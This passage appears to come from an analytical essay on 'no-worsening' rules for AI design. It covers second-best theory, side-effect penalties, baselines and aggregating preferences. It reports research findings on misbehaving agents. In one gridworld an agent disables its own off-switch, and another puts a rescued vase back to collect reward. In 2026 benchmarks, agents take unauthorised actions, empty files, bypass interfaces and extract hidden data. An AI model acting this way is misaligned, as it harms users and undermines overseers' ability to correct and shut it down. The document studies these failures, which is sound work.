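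More of each good is better throughout this example. Only the direction in which a price should move changes, and prices matter to people here only as a means of getting goods. A rule against reducing the amount of any of the three goods would forbid cutting the price from 1.33 to 1, because people would get less of two of them, but the cut would be allowed if the rule were instead that no price may move further from its cost.

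The philosopher Schwarz makes a similar distinction in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*. He points out that the theorem concerns the ideal ratios between quantities that trade off against one another, so it doesn't show that people should give up on getting close to an ideal made of things they value for their own sake. If each of those things contributes to value separately and more of it is always better, he finds it plausible that the best achievable state is also the closest to the ideal. This is a good reason for designers to list what people ultimately care about instead of the means to it. It helps less when the ultimate goods are hard to measure, because designers may then have to list the means.

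Wiens (2019) argues in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* that the theorem also applies to principles. If a society can't reach the ideal balance between freedom and equality, it shouldn't necessarily aim for the ideal balance between freedom and security. But this claim is about balances, so more freedom could still always be better, other things equal.

Regulators rarely know enough to calculate the second-best price. Ng argued that without this knowledge, following the ideal rules one at a time is the best policy under quite general conditions. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputes this because the effect of any policy change depends on its context. In the numerical example, setting the price equal to cost helps if the price started above about 1.79 but does harm if it started between 1 and 1.79. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best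 Theory* dismisses second best as a feature of one theoretical model that is no use for analysing real policy. That may be fair to the theorem's exact conditions, but it doesn't make it safer to assume that each price has a fixed direction of improvement.

### Do comparisons need an ideal?

A no-worsening rule only compares the present state with alternatives and doesn't use an ideal. Sen defended this approach for politics in *The Idea of Justice* (2009). He argued that people can recognise that one arrangement is more just than another without knowing what a perfectly just society would be, as they can compare the heights of two mountains without knowing that Everest is the tallest. The ranking can also be incomplete, covering only the cases where reasonable principles agree.

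Sen added that even knowing the ideal wouldn't settle comparisons between the other options. Someone who likes red wine best may prefer white wine to a mixture of the two, although the mixture is more like red.

Gaus replied in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016) that this works well only if institutions don't interact much. If they do, a series of genuine improvements can lead away from the best society. Suppose a country can adopt any combination of three reforms:

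| Reforms adopted | Value |
|---|---|
| None (today) | 5 |
| A | 6 |
| B | 4 |
| C | 4 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 5 |
| B and C | 10 |
| All three | 7 |

A government that makes one change at a time, and only if it is an improvement, adopts A and then stops, because any further single change would make things worse. The best society was two changes away before the government adopted A and is three away afterward. B has no fixed direction in this example, since it lowers value on its own but raises it once C is in place.

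Sen could answer that people can also compare today with B and C together, and that this requires no ideal either. Gaus responds that people know much less about societies very different from their own, so those comparisons are unreliable. He also thinks people may be wrong about what the ideal is, so he doesn't conclude that they should simply pursue it. Wiens goes further in a 2025 book and denies that models of ideal societies can show people what to aim for.

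Gaus's objection is weaker against a safety rule than against a theory of progress. The government in the example ended at 6, which is better than 5. It missed a large gain but did no harm, because its comparisons were correct. Interactions cause harm when they make the comparisons wrong, as when a regulator assumes that a lower price is always better.

### Do directions hold in extreme states?

People learn which direction is better from the conditions they have lived in. If designers ask users about levels of diversity between 2 and 6, users will always say that more is better, whether the best level is 6.5, 20 or has no upper limit. A powerful optimiser may then push diversity far beyond the range the questions covered. A no-worsening rule doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how far attributes can fall.

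One solution is to cap each attribute at the highest level for which people have confirmed the direction. This requires one more number per attribute, but a cap is easier to supply than a best level because it only has to be known to be safe. If the recommender may raise each attribute by at most one unit, the best it can reach under the caps without lowering any attribute is (3, 3, 6.4, 6.4), worth 18.81. Without the caps it could reach 19.48, so in this example they reduce the possible gain by about a fifth.

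Capping each attribute separately doesn't prevent dangerous combinations. Suppose two medicines each help on their own but are harmful together, and a patient is taking neither. A doctor who asks about each one separately will learn that more is better, up to a safe dose. A rule that only caps each dose will then permit both.

Ordinary conditions can hide this kind of dependence. If almost every post on a platform is accurate, people will say that wider reach is good, and they'll be right as long as accuracy stays high. But if a system lets accuracy collapse to gain reach, wider reach makes things worse. The no-worsening rule forbids that loss of accuracy, but only if accuracy is on the list.

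The guarantee requires each direction to hold only along the path from the old state to the new one, because its proof changes one attribute at a time. A designer can therefore let the system make a small change, ask for the directions again, and continue. With 20 attributes, 50 rounds take 1,000 questions, far fewer than ten million, because the system visits only a few of the possible states.

This works if no direction of improvement reverses within a single round and people can judge the state they have reached. Judging that state gets harder as the system moves further from where it started. Users who have never seen a platform with five times its present diversity may not know whether they would want even more.

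## What has to be specified before directions can be used?

The no-worsening rule protects an attribute only if it is on the list, even when its direction of improvement never reverses. Suppose the recommender's designers list ad revenue, engagement quality and diversity but forget community well-being. A system that maximises revenue under the rule then cuts well-being to zero and ends at (7.75, 2, 6, 0). That state is worth 15.7, less than the starting value of 16. If well-being had been on the list, the same system would have ended at a state worth 18.9.

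A designer who specifies values in full also needs the list of what matters, because a system that maximises a value function without well-being drives well-being to zero. Specifying only directions takes less work for each entry but leaves the number of entries unchanged.

### Protecting options instead of attributes

Some researchers have tried to do without a list. Their idea was that most damage closes off options. For example, a robot that breaks a vase can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed charging an agent for the options it loses. Let $R(x;y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 1 if it is already there to 0 if it can never get there. The penalty for being in state $s_t$ instead of a baseline state $s'_t$ is the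 average loss over all states $s$:

$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{s}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big).$$

The agent maximises its task reward minus this penalty times a weight. In one test, a box blocks the way to a goal in a small grid. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it is stuck for good. A slightly longer route pushes it aside. Trapping the box makes more states unreachable, so the agent took the longer route. An older penalty, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline, failed this test because the agent can't exactly undo either push, so the older penalty was at its maximum for both.

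Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced states with goals. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. If $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on goal $i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, the penalty before scaling is

$$\sum_i \big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

The goals don't have to be ones that people hold. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so an agent that protects its ability to pursue many goals will probably protect its ability to pursue the ones people care about. Turner and colleagues generated goals at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in their small grids.

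Both methods avoid the list but need a weight on the penalty to trade off the task against everything else. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, breaking eggs is as irreversible as breaking a vase, but an agent asked for an omelette should break the eggs. The weight must be low enough that the agent still makes the omelette, yet high enough that it won't break a vase to save a few steps. A no-worsening rule needs no weight, but it permits the omelette only if the designer has left intact eggs off the list.

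The right weight can be hard to find. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, warn that if designers lower the weight until the agent becomes useful, a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to causing damage. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a way to adjust the weight while the agent operates, with a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes, but this still requires some way to recognise those outcomes.

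These penalties can also discourage improvements. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent found a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, it should use it, but a penalty on impact would encourage it not to. They conclude that a measure of side effects must include some information about which effects are bad. One bit per attribute would supply much of that information, but the designer would then be listing attributes again.

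### Finding out what belongs on the list

People have arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so its present state contains clues about what they value. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) describes an algorithm that infers what people wanted by considering what they might have done before a robot arrived. In an example from *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), a robot can reach its goal along a paved path or across a carpet. If the carpet is pristine, people have probably avoided walking on it, so the robot should too.

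The state of something can show what people want only if they have had time to affect it. A carpet laid yesterday is clean even if nobody cares about keeping it clean. Likewise, nobody arranged the recommender's original random ranking, so its high diversity doesn't show that anyone wants diversity.

An agent can also ask which changes are allowed. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe an agent that sorts the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. It leaves the last group alone until someone gives permission. This is stricter than a no-worsening rule, because the agent may not even improve a feature without permission.

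Most features aren't worth asking about. In the paper's main example, a robot has to turn off a switch across an office. The fastest route dirties a carpet. The alternatives all require opening a particular door, and some also require moving one of two boxes. A third box and another door are irrelevant, because no best route changes them whatever the user says. To find the relevant features, the robot plans its best route as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature, and notes which ones the route changes. It then forbids changing various combinations of those and plans again, until no new feature appears. In this example, it finds the carpet, the first door and the first two boxes.

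If the robot may ask about only a few features, it picks the set that minimises its worst-case regret, which is the most by which another set of questions might have turned out better. Zhang, Durfee and Singh tested this in 1,500 random offices with ten carpets each. The advantage over a simpler method was largest when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant. When it could ask about nearly all of them, the choice hardly mattered. In a later paper, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, they try to find a safe plan, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible.

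This can greatly reduce the number of questions, and similar planning could do the same for questions about directions. But the robot starts with a complete model of the office. It can ask about the risk of the cat escaping through an open door only if its model includes the cat.

### What do current agents damage?

A language model already knows that people don't want to lose their files, but tests from 2026 suggest that this knowledge isn't enough to replace a list of what to protect. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) points out that an instruction is an imperfect proxy for what a user intends. Agents often complete the instruction while damaging something else.

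*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports on 11 models that each attempted 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent did something the user hadn't authorised, such as contacting the wrong person. This rate varied by a factor of 4.7 between models that completed similar shares of the tasks. It was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% on the other tasks. A list of protected attributes might not help much with ambiguous requests, because the agent may misunderstand what the user wants done.

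*VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents cause harm while completing a task. In one task, the user asks an agent to append one file to another, using a script that won't add the same content twice if it runs again. The agent meets the last requirement by emptying the file it copied from. Across 150 such tasks, leading agents completed 95%, but only 37% without the harm being tested for. The researchers kept only tasks on which earlier agents had caused harm, so the figures show that more capable agents still make many of the same mistakes, but not how often agents cause harm in ordinary use.

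A no-worsening rule that covered the contents of existing files would have forbidden emptying the file. But the rule would need an exception for cases where a user asks an agent to delete something.

### From known requirements to unknown ones

Designers can't list every requirement, but they can test whether a system that meets the requirements it was trained on also meets others. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) treats this as a statistical problem. It represents what people want as a large population of requirements, each with its own measure of loss, set of situations and threshold for acceptable loss. A self-driving car, for example, might have to imitate human drivers fairly well on ordinary roads and rarely hit anything in hazardous situations.

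Once the car imitates humans well enough, imitating them better can't make up for collisions. The thresholds therefore work similarly to the baselines in a no-worsening rule. However, each kind of requirement still counts according to the share of the population that concerns it.

To test a finished model, developers draw new requirements at random. If losses lie between 0 and 1, they need

$$n=\left\lceil\frac{2\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}\right\rceil \text{ requirements and } k=\left\lceil\frac{\ln 2}{2\gamma^2}\right\rceil \text{ examples of each.}$$

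The model passes if its average loss is within the threshold on every requirement tested. A model that exceeds the threshold by more than $\gamma$ on more than a fraction $\epsilon$ of all requirements passes with probability at most $\delta$. For $\epsilon=1\%$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\delta=5\%$, the test needs 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples in total, however large the model is.

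The guarantee covers only the population of requirements that someone chose. If none of the 600 requirements concerns community well-being, a model can pass them all and still ruin it. Developers who use the failures to improve the model also need new requirements for the next test.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua don't establish when success in training extends to unseen requirements. They prove that a training method can satisfy all the known ones if a single model could satisfy them by some margin and each round of training finds a nearly best model for its current priorities. For 20 requirements, an effective margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their bound is more than 19,000 rounds, each of which produces a model. They suggest that an AI agent could propose missing requirements, but it might have the same blind spots as the model it is meant to test.

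### Measuring the attribute itself

Once well-being is on the list, someone has to detect whether it has fallen. If the designers use an indicator, the rule protects the indicator rather than well-being itself. For example, if they count complaints and forbid any increase, the system could comply by making the complaint form harder to find. The rule would also forbid making the form easier to find, because complaints would rise even if nobody were worse off.

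Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalised for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions produce toxic waste, while others produce harmless substances such as oxygen. The AI has a reason to choose the reaction with the least waste by mass, even if most of that waste is toxic. Changing the weight on the penalty doesn't help, because the plant either stays idle or may release the toxic waste. A no-worsening rule based on mass could also prevent an improvement, because it would stop a plant that now releases one tonne of toxic waste from switching to a reaction that releases three tonnes of oxygen.

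An average can also hide a serious decline. In a driving example from Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, a model that predicts human driving slightly better on wide, ordinary roads can get a better overall score while responding far worse to rare hazards. Measuring the hazards separately solves this, but it adds another measure to the list.

Specifying values in full also requires measurements, and usually better ones. For directions, a measure only has to rise when well-being rises and fall when it falls, so a survey score and its square work equally well. If the full values are combined in a weighted sum, each extra point on the survey must also represent the same amount of well-being.

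### Choosing the baseline

Relying on directions also requires a baseline. A complete value function picks out the best feasible state without one, but a no-worsening rule can't be applied until someone chooses what to compare outcomes with. Each of the usual baselines can give a bad answer.

If the baseline is the starting state, an agent may try to stop changes that would have happened anyway. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt toward a hungry customer. An agent with a safety penalty for losing options relative to the start took the sushi off the belt, which stopped the customer from eating it. That agent scored 0, while an agent with no penalty scored 0.8, where 1 is the best possible score.

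A fixed starting state can also make the no-worsening rule impossible to satisfy. Suppose users spend less time on the platform, and the recommender's limit on room falls from 100 to 70. The starting state, (2, 2, 6, 6), uses 80, so every feasible state now leaves at least one attribute below its baseline.

Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had never acted avoids both problems. But in another of these tests, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. The agent collected its reward and put the vase back on the belt. Knowing the direction removes this incentive, because a no-worsening rule doesn't penalise the improvement from a broken vase to a whole one. But the rule would still let the agent put the vase back, since a broken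 vase is no worse than the baseline.

A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, protects the rescued vase. It can miss delayed harm unless the agent also predicts what will happen later. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The usual forecast assumes the agent does nothing after opening the door, so the agent is penalised for the broken vase even if it then closes the door. A no-worsening rule with this forecast would forbid opening the door.

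The stepwise baseline also fails when doing nothing is dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, and Krakovna and colleagues note that the agent then isn't penalised for spilling coffee in the car. Continuing to follow the road would be a better baseline, but designing such a safe default takes expert knowledge of each task.

Turner and colleagues compared versions of their penalty in five small grids. All the versions below avoided trapping a crate in a corner and bumping into a person, but they differed on the other three tests:

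| Baseline | What the penalty covers | Leaves its off-switch working | Keeps the rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | all changes | no | yes | no |
| Agent never acted | all changes | yes | no | yes |
| Stepwise | all changes | yes | yes | yes |
| Stepwise | losses only | no | yes | yes |

The version in the last row is the closest to a no-worsening rule, since it penalised only decreases in the agent's ability to pursue goals. The agent disabled its off-switch because staying on increased that ability. A no-worsening rule would permit the same thing unless people's ability to switch the system off is on the list of things that must not get worse. Penalising every change prevents this, but Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can also impede changes people want.

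### Whose directions?

In the cases so far, everyone agrees on which direction is better. If some users want more diversity and others want less, a rule that protects all of them must keep diversity at its baseline. Even rare disagreement has this effect in a large population. If one person in a million wants the opposite of everyone else, that is about 8,000 people worldwide.

*A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post, applies this objection to an AI that acts on behalf of billions of people. The post claims that anything such an AI could do, including doing nothing, would make someone worse off, so a rule that permits only Pareto improvements would rule out every option.

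The post considers this rule as a way to repair a proposal by Yudkowsky in which a delegate represents each person. The delegates negotiate on the assumption that chance settles the vote if they don't agree, which gives power to people who want to hurt others. Suppose Bill wants everyone else to suffer, and his delegate has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding alone. The other delegates would accept any concession less bad than a one-in-a-thousand chance of what Bill wants, so he can demand more if he wants to do more harm.

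A rule that forbids losses relative to doing nothing always permits doing nothing, so the claim that it permits nothing goes too far. Whether it permits anything more depends on what counts as a loss. Calabresi also counted envy and moral disapproval as losses when he argued that Pareto improvements don't exist. If only each person's own health, income and so on count, curing Bill's neighbour can be an improvement however much Bill resents it. But someone has to decide not to count Bill's resentment, and the directions don't supply that value judgment.

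A majority vote on each direction wouldn't be a safe way to settle disagreements. The post describes a united 51% who would mildly enjoy seeing the other 49% suffer. If people voted on whether more well-being for the minority is better, the majority would choose the wrong direction. The post argues that each person needs meaningful influence over any preferences an AI adopts about her. People could be allowed to set directions only for attributes of their own lives, but that wouldn't settle disputes about shared attributes such as content diversity.

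Specifying values in full requires the same decisions, plus a way to weigh one person's preferences against another's. Unusual preferences can do more damage in this case. One method in the post rescales everyone's utility function to variance 1 and adds them up. If an ordinary person finds half of the $N$ options good and half bad, the gap between good and bad is 2 after rescaling. Bob wants exactly one option and finds all the others equally bad, so his gap is about $\sqrt N$. With $10^{21}$ options, Bob outweighs about 16 billion ordinary people and gets the option he wants.

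Under a no-worsening rule, Bob and Bill can block changes but can't push anyone else below the baseline. This advantage depends on the baseline containing no threats. If "worse" means worse than a lottery in which Bill might decide everything, some very bad outcomes count as improvements.

### Getting a system to follow the rule

Developers can enforce parts of a no-worsening rule from outside the system, for example by denying an agent access to files it doesn't need. External barriers can't protect attributes like community well-being, so the system has to learn the rule for those attributes and act on it, just as it would with a complete value function.

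Knowing that something is harmful may not be enough to keep an agent from doing it. *SEAM* (2026) covers everyday hazards, such as allergies and drug interactions, that an agent can notice only by combining two facts that each seem harmless. Its main finding, given in its subtitle, is that agents "Know the Harm Between Screens, and Commit It Anyway". If so, adding the hazard to a list of things to protect against would not by itself change what the agents do.

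Agents may also break rules when a task becomes difficult. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) examined 216 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 at long computer tasks. When the agents ran into obstacles, they often resorted to workarounds to finish. They bypassed the interface that users see in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%.

Developers can train a system to follow the rule, but what it learns may not carry over to new situations. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give the example of a program that learns to detect cows from pictures of cows in grassy fields. It may rely on the grass and fail to recognise a cow standing on sand.

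A system trained on examples in which it must not reduce diversity or well-being might learn to protect those two attributes only in situations like those in its training examples. Developers could check for this by training a system on 15 of 20 listed attributes, then telling it the directions of the other five and testing whether it protects them too.
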